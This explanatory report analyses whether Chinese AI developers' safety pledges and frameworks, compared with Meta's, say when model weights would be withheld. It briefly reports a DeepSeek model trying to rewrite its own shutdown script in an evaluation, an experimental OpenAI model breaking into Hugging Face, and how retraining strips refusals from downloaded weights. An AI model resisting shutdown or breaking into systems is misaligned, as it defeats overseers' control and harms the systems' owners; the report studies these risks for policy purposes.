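# Whether Chinese AI Developers' Safety Pledges Say When Model Weights Would Be Withheld

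## What counts as a condition for withholding weights?

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest AI models that anyone can download. People who download a model get its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which let them run and alter it. *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight in August 2026.

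A withholding condition is a stated circumstance in which a developer will not release a model's weights, or will delay their release. A safety pledge can be long and detailed without including one. Many Chinese developers have made public safety pledges since December 2024. For most of that period no known Chinese pledge contained a withholding condition, but DeepSeek's has included one since 3 December 2026. DeepSeek will not publish the weights of a model that matches the leading models in a risk area unless its own analysis shows a recorded margin of safety, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the news site Guancha (观察者网). Guancha also noted that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day.

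### What a developer gives up on release

In a hosted service, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and lets people use the model through a website or an API (a connection through which other software sends requests). In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online for download. People often call such models "open source", which Hall describes as imprecise shorthand, since the developers don't usually publish the training data or code.

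The difference is mostly control. The operator of a hosted service can monitor how people use the model, cut off a user who seems to be planning an attack, and filter inputs and outputs on its servers. It can also tighten a safeguard overnight or take the whole model down. A developer has none of these controls over weights that others have downloaded.

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026). The 40% rate applies to anyone who runs the weights without adding their own filters. This was one evaluation of one behaviour, and the gap could well be different for others, such as responses to requests about pathogens.

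Developers also lose control over updates when they release weights, though this loss is less obvious. A developer can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to switch to it, and the old version stays in circulation. Because weights are ordinary data, copies sit on private drives, company servers and mirror sites after release, and the developer can neither list them all nor switch them off. Licences do little to prevent this. DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the MIT license, which lets anyone copy, change and pass on the files, and a stricter licence would restrain only people who chose to follow it.

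Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. The tendency to refuse is stored in the weights with everything else the model has learned, so a user who has the weights can change that tendency by training the model further. An open-weight release gives everyone this kind of access, which a hosted service can deny its users.

Releasing weights also has benefits, including for safety. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate, after the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued more generally to Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere. This is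 a good argument against withholding a model that adds little to what people can already download, but it is much weaker for a model that would be the most dangerous one ever published. Withholding conditions exist for that case, and waiting is most valuable there because release cannot be undone.

### Safety frameworks

Such a condition usually appears in a safety framework, a published document in which a developer says which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a given level. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted a framework that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, none of them Chinese.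 California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

METR sorted the contents of the twelve documents into nine common elements. Five cover the capability levels that count as dangerous, tests that draw out a model's full ability, the timing of those tests, oversight, and how the company revises the document. The other four cover what the company does about a dangerous model. All twelve companies commit to safeguards on deployment, and eleven commit to protecting the weights from theft. Nine, all but Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA, state conditions for halting deployment. Eight state conditions for halting development.

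Not all of those nine conditions apply easily to weights. METR's category covers commitments to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities emerge before the right safeguards are in place. A company that hosts its model can make that judgement late or get it wrong and still withdraw the model, but a company that publishes weights has to get it right beforehand. The near-universal promise to protect weights from theft is also awkward to apply, because an open-weight release gives away what those security measures protect. A framework for a developer that publishes weights therefore needs to address publication explicitly, which a general clause about "deployment" may not do.

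### Four promises and five questions

Safety documents often blur four different promises, including promises to test and promises to mitigate. A promise to test commits a developer only to measuring something. A company could keep that promise, find that its model gives real help with a biological weapon, and still publish the weights. A promise to mitigate commits the developer to reducing the risk, for instance by training the model to refuse, but the release still goes ahead. With open weights, the value of that promise depends heavily on whether the mitigation survives retraining by users.

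Only promises to delay release and promises not to release are withholding conditions. A developer that promises to delay withholds the weights until something has happened, such as a test ending or vulnerable software being fixed, while one that promises not to release withholds them for as long as the stated risk remains. Many real clauses are hybrids. For example, "we will release the model once safeguards bring the risk down" can amount to a refusal or to a formality. A reader can get most of the detail needed to tell which by asking five questions.

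1. What triggers the condition? It might be a test score, a comparison with other models, or a judgement about remaining risk. The vaguer the trigger, the easier it is to decide that a given model has not reached it.
2. How does the developer test the model? Before an open-weight release, the tests should run without server filters and should allow for retraining by users.
3. Who decides, and does that person or committee also answer for the launch date?
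4. What follows? The developer might delay, refuse, or publish a weaker version.
5. What do outsiders learn, and do they learn it when the answer was no?

### Meta's framework as a trial case

Meta, the American owner of Facebook, is a useful developer to test these on. It has published weights since its first Llama models in February 2023, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that many Chinese labs initially built on Llama. Meta (2025) set out its first framework in February of that year, with three levels of risk: moderate, high and critical. In April 2026 it replaced that document with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

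| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High: the model gives "significant uplift" towards a catastrophic attack. Critical: it would "uniquely enable" one. | High: deployment could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. Critical: further development could do so, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. |
| Risk areas | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
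| Testing | Automated and human evaluations, chosen for each model and its planned release | Similar, plus extra training before an open-weight release to find the upper limit of the model's abilities |
| Who decides | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| What follows | High: "Do not release", and reduce the risk to moderate. Critical: stop development. | High: deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Critical: the same for deployment, and develop only if risks are acceptable. |
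| What outsiders learn | Model cards and research papers | A report with each release, giving the risk level and the reasons for the decision |

The 2025 version of Meta's framework plainly contained a withholding condition, with the words "Do not release," even though Meta stated in the same document that it intended to keep releasing models openly. The trigger was the weak point, because Meta wrote that the science of evaluation was too immature for firm numbers on uplift, so senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment. A commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, called the commitment very high-level and thought that the cyber outcomes set a very high bar.

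Meta described the revision as "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). But the framework's change log shows that Meta changed the measure for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the measure for critical-risk models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

The new text is a retreat in tone, but the underlying rule changed less. Under the 2025 text, Meta could already release a high-risk model after reducing its risk to moderate, and could resume work on a critical one once it had found adequate safeguards. The new text is also broader in places. A model can now count as critical if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, whereas the old test was whether the model would "uniquely enable" one.

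For open weights, the new label may even have the same effect as the old one. Meta now says it will consider adversaries who can change the model's behaviour through continued training when it checks safeguards for an open-weight release. Refusals are among the main safeguards against misuse, and retraining can remove them. If a high-risk model's safeguards fail that check, Meta cannot show that the risk has fallen to moderate, and on a strict reading of its rule it would withhold the weights. It is hard to know in advance whether Meta would read the rule that strictly.

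Meta's new framework sets a more exact condition for delaying a deployment than anything in the old table of risk levels. Meta starts its cyber testing with simple hacking challenges, in which the model has ten attempts to break into a single weakly defended machine or solve a self-contained puzzle. If the model's success rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it as high-risk and will not go ahead with that deployment until it has finished harder and more realistic tests. Outsiders could in principle check whether Meta keeps this promise. For open-weight releases, the assessment also covers what the model can do after fine-tuning (further training on chosen material).

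The biological example is less reassuring. As an illustration of what it would accept, Meta gives a rate of at least 80% refusals or safe answers on a set of requests related to biological weapons, and at least 40% when testers use typical methods of getting round refusals. These rates are much less informative about weights that a user can retrain than about a hosted service. Meta gives no separate figure for open release, though it writes that it may set a stricter standard where the deployment context increases the risk.

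Meta has since used the framework for both kinds of access. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found that the remaining risk was acceptable for deploying the model within Meta AI, the company's own assistant. On 10 August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop and trained partly on Muse Spark's outputs. Verdict reported that Meta said it had evaluated Muse Glimmer under the framework and assessed it for open-weight release. Meta also promised to open the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). A withholding condition can lead a developer to publish the weaker model first, but nothing in these accounts suggests that Meta did so because of risk.

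The 2026 version clearly improves disclosure. Meta commits to publishing a report for each release, open or closed, and an updated one if a model moves from a hosted service to open weights. But because these reports are tied to releases, Meta would not have to tell the public if it tested a model, found it too dangerous and kept the weights. It would give "relevant authorities" a summary of the risks from internal use, and only as it judged appropriate.

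## What did the December 2024 industry commitments promise?

China's main pledge is a joint one, and it is far shorter than the framework Meta wrote alone for its own models. Seventeen companies endorsed it on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It has a preamble and six commitments, each a paragraph long. The signatories promise to test models before release and to take safety measures when they open-source them, but they don't name any circumstance in which they would withhold a model's weights.

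### Who wrote the text and who signed it

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, drafted the commitments. It issued them through the AI Industry Alliance of China, according to CAICT's research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat.

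The pledge is voluntary and has no means of enforcement, but the ministry's backing gives it some weight. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed to a precedent. Working groups at the alliance made recommendations and produced an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and these later became a foundation for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

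Most of the large Chinese developers signed at the start, including the technology groups Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and ByteDance's Volcano Engine. The younger model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed. The remaining seven signatories were iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. The English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest", a literal translation of 深度求索, because it translates the companies' legal names.

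Two important open-weight developers, StepFun and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, are not among the signatories. Five more companies had joined by July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025): the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026. StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the Shanghai Consensus, a July 2025 statement in which scientists and other experts called for verifiable red lines on AI behaviour. His signature indicates personal concern but doesn't commit his company to anything.

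### What the signatories agreed to do

The six commitments are roughly as follows.

1. Set up a safety team with a designated leader, define risk baselines, take safety measures for open-source releases, and manage risk throughout development and deployment.
2. Test models before releasing or updating them.
3. Guard training data against poisoning (deliberate corruption), encrypt operational data and restrict access to it.
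4. Monitor the hardware and software that run AI systems, try to break into them regularly, and prepare for incidents.
5. Tell the public about safety measures and about each model's abilities, limits and risks.
6. Research the risks of newer applications, such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings.

Much of this is ordinary information security, but three passages in the first two commitments matter for model weights. The Chinese wording helps in reading them, and it appears in the July 2025 update, *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The update was published by the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. Concordia AI found that it left the first five commitments unchanged.

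Signatories promise to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The Chinese is 开源时采取相应的安全措施, roughly "when open-sourcing, take corresponding safety measures". It is a little more precise than the English because it refers to releasing a model, not to open-source projects in general. It also assumes that the model will be released. On a generous reading, "corresponding" means that the measures should grow with the risk. For a dangerous enough model, the only adequate measure would then be to withhold the weights. The words allow that reading but don't require it. A developer that trained its model to refuse some requests and added a warning to the download page could reasonably say it had complied.

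The promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines" could be more demanding, since a company could treat a baseline as a red line. But in the Chinese text the baselines must fit "actual needs" (符合实际需求), and each company decides what it needs. The baselines could therefore vary widely, as CAICT's own report shows. When discussing how companies should set red lines and minimum requirements, it cites Alibaba's compliance points on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For frontier risks it cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it describes as having safety baselines and allowing deployment only of models at medium risk or below. CAICT evidently knew that a developer could tie a baseline to a release decision, but the commitments don't require this. DeepSeek later set such a line for weights in its December 2026 policy.

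The testing clause is the firmest of the three because it has a deadline. Specialists must "rigorously test AI models prior to their release or update", whether the models are open-weight or hosted. The Chinese text specifies red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but has no equivalent of "rigorously". The clause is weaker on what to test. For large models, companies should prioritize understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These are areas where a model might fail a customer. The clause does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, where the danger is that a model performs well.

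The commitments do poorly on the five questions. The trigger is a baseline that each company sets for itself. Companies need not test models without server filters or account for retraining by users. Each company must name a leader responsible for AI safety, but that person has no stated power to stop a release. Companies should tell the public about a model's limits and potential risks, for example through model documentation or service agreements, but they need not publish test results or anything about a model they decide to withhold.

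The signatories promised only to test their models and mitigate risks. The three passages don't specify what happens after a failed test, and they don't mention delaying release, refusing to release or releasing a weaker version. The closest wording is a general promise to "clearly outline processes and measures for risk identification and mitigation". The Chinese text uses 应对 ("respond to") where the English uses "mitigation", and a response could in principle include withholding a model. But each company writes its own process and could leave that option out.

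### What companies reported in 2025

CAICT followed up by asking signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Concordia AI took this as a sign that CAICT seriously intended the companies to carry out the commitments. That seems fair, since CAICT would be unlikely to set a reporting deadline for a purely ceremonial pledge.

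Eighteen companies disclosed what they were doing in July 2025, and CAICT and the alliance published 43 typical practices on a website. These covered team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. Concordia AI described the summaries as "relatively generic", without detailed insight into individual companies. This lack of detail is a serious limitation for baselines in particular, because outsiders learn very little from knowing that a baseline exists unless they also know where the company set it and what happens when a model crosses it.

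CAICT does not list open-weight release among the topics in its account of the 43 practices. A company may have described a rule about weights in its disclosure, but neither CAICT nor Concordia AI mentions one.

The omission is odd, because CAICT wrote in the same report that open-sourcing makes models easier to misuse and that simple back-end safeguards are hard to apply to open-source models. Its guidance for developers covers data cleaning, safety training and red-teaming, but includes no point at which a developer would decide against release. The closest it comes is its deployment advice, which is to test the configuration, connected data and guardrails before a model goes online and fix any problems. This advice suits hosted services much better than open-weight releases.

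### What the follow-up plan added

CnAISDA announced the updated commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Signatories of the original had promised to research the risks of agents and robots. The new version replaces those examples with a promise to "prevent safety and security risks in frontier fields", including the abuse of AI in high-risk scenarios. It also adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, public education and sharing experience of risk management.

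The new wording on abuse is the change most relevant to model weights. A developer can do little about abuse once its weights are public, so a sincere promise to prevent abuse seems to imply withholding the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model. But Concordia AI noted that the update does not define the frontier risks, and it gives no level of danger at which a company must act. At the same event, Yu Xiaohui, who heads CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, but the text does not mention any of these.

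CAICT said it would next work with the signatories on further disclosure and testing. Its January 2026 report suggested that sandbox trials (tests in a closed environment) and work with third parties could help check whether companies' disclosures were true. Outside checking was still a proposal more than a year after the first companies signed. It would be an improvement, but CAICT did not propose any rule on what a company should do with a model that failed testing.

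The commitments are not known to have been revised in 2026. The headlines of the briefs in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* from May to late October that year mention a new version of a separate AI safety governance framework from the standards committee TC260, but no new version of the commitments. China Daily reported in February 2026 that the International AI Safety Report had highlighted the 17 companies' voluntary commitments.

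### Convergence and its critics

Singer read the commitments as evidence of "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers. He compared them with the Seoul commitments and found similar promises on red-teaming, transparency and safety organisation, sometimes in identical language. He thought the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly. In his view, China often prepares to join an international effort by first launching a domestic version in its own political vocabulary. For example, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative shortly before it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023.

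Singer also found differences between the two texts. The Chinese text goes further on data and infrastructure security and has a line on open source. The Seoul commitments concentrate on red lines and what a company does when a model reaches one, including a promise not to deploy a model whose risks it cannot keep below its thresholds. Singer suggested that red lines may have looked too restrictive in China when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Even the best-known case for convergence therefore covers teams, tests and disclosure, but not withholding a model. CAICT later summarised the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release, and left out the promise not to deploy.

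China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) called the convergence "imagined", arguing that Chinese institutions use the same words for different things. In March 2025, for example, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released standards whose version of red-teaming requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. The standards list 31 main risks, headed by violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Ten of the 17 original signatories had input into these standards.

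China Media Project also asked Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur cultural preservation. GLM-4.5 and R1-0528 produced praise for the government's efforts to preserve ethnic cultures instead of naming any programmes. Qwen3 recommended some programmes, mixed with official language about national unity.

This is good evidence that a signatory could red-team a model thoroughly without asking it about pathogens. It is weaker evidence of what the signatories meant by their pledge, because companies that must pass the regulator's tests have an obvious reason to help write them, whatever else they worry about. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), the alliance's own safety benchmark, launched with CAICT in April 2024, included questions on hazardous chemicals alongside the more usual content tests.

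Failing the regulator's tests can also stop a launch, whereas the commitments set no consequence for failure. Developers of chatbots and image generators for the public must register them, give regulators access before launch, and get approval from both provincial and national authorities. Chinese developers are therefore used to the idea that a launch can depend on test results. But according to Concordia AI, the system applies to public services and mainly screens their content, so it is a poor guide to whether a developer would upload the weights of a model with dangerous scientific or cyber abilities.

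By October 2025 Singer had shifted his emphasis to compliance. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that a key indicator would be whether Chinese developers kept their commitments. They also wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the July update, which they called the second round of commitments. A reader commented beneath the article that this was "highly misleading". The commenter said the July update was only the alliance's follow-up work plan, which companies had not signed because it set out future tasks, and that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were implementing the original pledge.

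The reply is persuasive on its main point, although "work plan" is a slightly inaccurate description of the July document, which consists of seven commitments and is presented as a code of conduct. Members of CnAISDA, which had no AI companies among its founding members, launched the update. Concordia AI described the five new signatories as joining the original 17, which gives no sign that DeepSeek had withdrawn. DeepSeek's absence from the update is therefore weak evidence that it had lost interest in safety.

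Compliance is harder to test than Elmgren and colleagues suggest, because a promise to take "appropriate" measures is difficult to break. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, argued that a safety pledge without outside verification gives Washington little reassurance, however sincere. Dong proposed repeatable third-party tests of a model's most troubling abilities before release, including writing attack code and spreading dangerous knowledge. Such tests could show whether a signatory had missed something serious in its own red-teaming, but not whether publishing the weights anyway broke the December 2024 commitments, which set no level of risk at which publication would be a breach.

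## Has Zhipu published a safety framework?

Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, does not appear to have published a safety framework. In May 2024, seven months before the industry commitments, it agreed to publish one by February 2025. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, Zhipu answered that it had no official published framework.

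The institute is a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. A year earlier Zhipu had given it the opposite answer, which probably explains why people often credit the company with a framework.

### The promise made in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the start of the AI Seoul Summit. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, wrote of a "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety" in the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

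MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, the Friday before the Paris summit. The summit was the deadline for publishing frameworks. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed by November 2025.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The part most relevant to model weights has four steps.

1. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It explains how it chose them and gives specific examples.
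2. It assesses each frontier model before deployment, including how well the safeguards hold up against foreseeable misuse.
3. It continues to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the residual risk, meaning what is left after mitigation, would stay below the thresholds.
4. If no mitigation can achieve that, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The fourth step is much stronger than anything in the December 2024 commitments, which set no consequence for a failed test. But each company was to set out the thresholds in its own framework. Zhipu in effect promised to write a withholding condition, and until it publishes its thresholds, nobody outside the company can tell which models it would have to withhold.

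### Does "deploy" include publishing weights?

The Seoul text does not define "deploy" or mention open-weight release. It refers to weights only in passages on security, where signatories promise to protect "unreleased model weights" from theft. The word "unreleased" suggests that the drafters knew some companies publish their weights, but it doesn't establish what obligations those companies have to the public when they do.

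On a narrow reading, a company deploys a model when it runs the model for users, so someone who downloads the weights and runs them would be deploying the model themselves. People in the industry sometimes use "deploy" this way. For example, the Future of Life Institute asks companies in its survey whether they can roll back a "deployed model" worldwide within twelve hours. Zhipu answered that it can, which could only be true of its hosted service.

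The broad reading, on which publishing weights is a form of deployment, is more convincing. The first signatories included Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, whose chief executive said in the UK government press release that it remained committed to open-sourcing its language models. If "deploy" excluded publication, either of them could have judged a model intolerably dangerous and published its weights without breaking the pledge. It seems unlikely that the governments meant to exempt the one kind of release that nobody can undo.

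### Can a developer keep the promise after release?

The Seoul signatories promised to monitor how close each model is to a threshold and to find additional mitigations as needed. A developer can do both for a hosted service, but it cannot add mitigations to weights that others have downloaded, and the existing ones may not last. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, noted in its July assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 that users who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

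A developer that publishes weights therefore has to meet the threshold when it releases them, without relying much on the model's refusals. It also has to leave some margin for better fine-tuning methods and tools that others will build later, because the promise is that risk will stay below the threshold.

A company can easily meet this standard if its model is too weak to cross the threshold even after hostile retraining. It can also use mitigations that work outside the model, such as waiting until software makers have fixed the flaws the model can exploit. A more dangerous model might meet the standard as a hosted service but not as a download. The Seoul text allows for this, since companies may take "deployment contexts" into account when they define thresholds. So the clause could require a developer to keep the weights private while still letting it sell access to the model.

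Zhipu could still argue that the clause does not bind it, because the commitments cover only frontier models, which the text defines as ones that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". GLM-5.2 ranked first among open-weight models on one widely used index, according to Forkast, but it was a few months behind the leading American models on cyber and biological tasks. On a strict reading, Zhipu could say that none of its models has ever qualified. That would be an odd position for a company that chose to sign a pledge on frontier AI, and it would excuse developers from planning for dangerous abilities until they had caught up with the leaders.

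Zhipu's freedom to set its own thresholds matters more. It could define intolerable risk by how much a model adds to the risk from models people can already download, and then publish almost any model that a competitor had matched. There are respectable arguments for such a rule, but no one could assess it until Zhipu stated it publicly.

### Who has looked for a framework

METR's index of published frameworks included twelve by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, and none was from Zhipu. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also names the signatories that had not published one: all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute.

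METR would probably have noted even a partial document from Zhipu. It included notes on IBM's summary of its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework for AI that runs on devices, although it counted neither company among the twelve.

Nationality is only part of the explanation, since three of the six companies are not Chinese. Nearly all of the six publish model weights. Open-weight developers may find a framework harder to write because many of the usual safeguards depend on keeping control of the model, although Meta also publishes weights and has written one.

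A November 2025 table from the Future of Life Institute (2025) differs, listing Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress. The wording nearly matches an option in the institute's company survey, so the table very likely repeats what Zhipu said about itself. METR, by contrast, indexes the documents themselves.

### What Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute

Zhipu deserves some credit for answering the Future of Life Institute's surveys. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not do so for the 2026 index, and the institute called Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers. Zhipu's answers for the July 2026 index differ in several places from those it gave in July 2025, which the institute published in full.

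| Subject | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | "Published & Implementation in progress" | "No official Safety Framework published (yet)" |
| Fine-tuning tests for dangerous abilities before release | Biological, chemical, cyber-offence, persuasion and political | Deceptive alignment and autonomy |
| Technical safety team | Confidential | A "Safety Center" for product safety, with ten or more technical staff |
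| If a model exceeds the company's unacceptable-risk level | Notify a regulator, not the public | The same |
| Plan for keeping human-level AI under control | Exists, but unpublished because Zhipu's models are not at that level | Exists, but unpublished because solutions are still uncertain |

The reversal in the first row probably doesn't mean that Zhipu published a framework and then took it down, since METR had found none in between. The form may partly explain the reversal. It had no option for a company that was implementing an unpublished framework, and Zhipu may have chosen the answer that mentioned implementation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) advised the company to "publicize the full safety framework", which suggests that its reviewers thought a fuller document existed. By July 2026, the institute was advising Zhipu to publish a framework and wrote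 that the company had "no published framework".

The word "yet" in the 2026 answer is part of the option's fixed wording, so it isn't evidence of a plan. The institute's reviewers gave Zhipu a D- for safety frameworks in both indexes, above DeepSeek's F, but that grade isn't evidence of a document either. In 2026 they gave the same D- to Alibaba, which also had no published framework, and the institute attributed both companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation.

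The question about notifying regulators asked whether the company has a written policy that applies even if it never releases the model. It defined unacceptable risk as a level that "bars deployment under your own safety framework". Read literally, Zhipu's answer implies that it has such a level and would withhold a model that exceeded it. This would be a withholding condition, but one known only to the company and perhaps a regulator. A ticked box is weak evidence of such a condition, though, because Chinese companies already have legal duties to report incidents, and whoever filled in the form may have had those in mind. It is also unclear whether the bar on deployment would apply to weights.

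The fine-tuning row is the most worrying for a company that publishes weights. In these tests, the developer trains its model to excel at something dangerous, as a malicious user could. OpenAI told the institute that it had skipped them for GPT-5.5, whose weights it keeps private, but had run them on biological and cyber abilities for gpt-oss, whose weights it published. Zhipu reported fine-tuning tests in both areas in 2025, but in neither for its current model in 2026. It may have tested those abilities by other methods, since the question covered only fine-tuning, but other methods are weaker evidence of what a determined user could get the model to do with access to its weights.

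Zhipu's other safety measures mostly suit its hosted service. The Safety Center works on preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), safety classifiers and an "online safety controller". The company also reported that it could tighten safeguards worldwide at short notice and had held a live emergency drill in the past year.

### The record since June 2026

In August, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that Zhipu had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and had not answered questions from the news site TechCrunch. That month, Zhipu announced that it would withhold the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company could not point to a published rule that required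 the delay.

There is less evidence for the autumn. The only new Zhipu policy found in news coverage was an option for business customers to have the company retain none of their data, which China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) described in September. It concerns users' privacy on the hosted platform and has no bearing on weights. Zhipu could also have described a release rule in a document such as its stock-market prospectus or the technical report on GLM-5. But both came out before the 2026 survey, so Zhipu evidently did not regard either as its safety framework.

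On this evidence, Zhipu has broken the promise it made in Seoul. The commitments let companies change their approach, but companies are supposed to explain the change publicly, and Zhipu is not known to have done so. Signatories may also withhold details of how they carry out the commitments if disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. That exception might justify redacting a framework, but it is hard to see how it could justify publishing none.

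A published framework would let outsiders see whether Zhipu had weakened its commitments, though it would not guarantee much else. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if they approached their own red lines. Outsiders could see those changes because the earlier versions were public. If Zhipu has an internal threshold for withholding weights, it could raise that threshold before its next release without anyone outside noticing.

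## What have founders said about keeping models open?

DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng and Zhipu founder Tang Jie have argued, publicly or to investors, for keeping their models open. Neither is known to have said how dangerous a model would have to be for him to stop publishing weights.

### Liang Wenfeng in July 2024

Liang made his earliest and firmest statement in a long interview that a sub-brand of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr published in July 2024. The interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had moved from open models to closed ones, and asked whether DeepSeek would follow. "We will not change to closed source," he answered, as translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race*. He thought it more important to have a strong technical ecosystem first.

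His other reasons were mostly about talent. He argued that keeping a model closed protects a company only for a while, because competitors catch up, as they had with OpenAI. He saw DeepSeek's lasting advantage as a team that had learned how to innovate, and he said that publishing helps attract such people because engineers take pride when others build on their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that DeepSeek lost nothing by it.

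That last claim considers only harm to DeepSeek and leaves out the people who would be hurt if a downloaded model made an attack easier. This was a small omission in 2024. DeepSeek's main model, V2, was then known largely for being cheap, and Liang estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same results. But in the same interview he predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental work a person can, would arrive within two, five or ten years. Read literally, his promise covered those models too, because he set no end date on it.

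A founder's plans can change quickly. In the same interview, Liang said that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money "in the short term". Two years later it had completed its first outside funding round at a valuation of roughly US$52 billion, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. He hadn't broken his word, because he had spoken only about the short term. He put no such qualifier on his answer about openness in 2024, but he had added one by 2026.

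### The investor meeting of May 2026

DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng spoke to investors for nearly four hours on 20 May 2026, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*. A Chinese transcript leaked in July, and the state-owned outlet Yicai reported on it. Reuters picked up Yicai's story and wrote that DeepSeek was "likely to keep its most advanced models open-source".

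The Chinese wording is arguably weaker than "likely", because 可能 can mean anything from "may" to "probably". In the copy hosted by the financial site Gelonghui, Liang says he thinks DeepSeek will open-source its models, and adds 最强的模型可能也是会开源的, roughly "the strongest models will probably be open-sourced too". He explains that he sees no clear benefit in keeping models closed.

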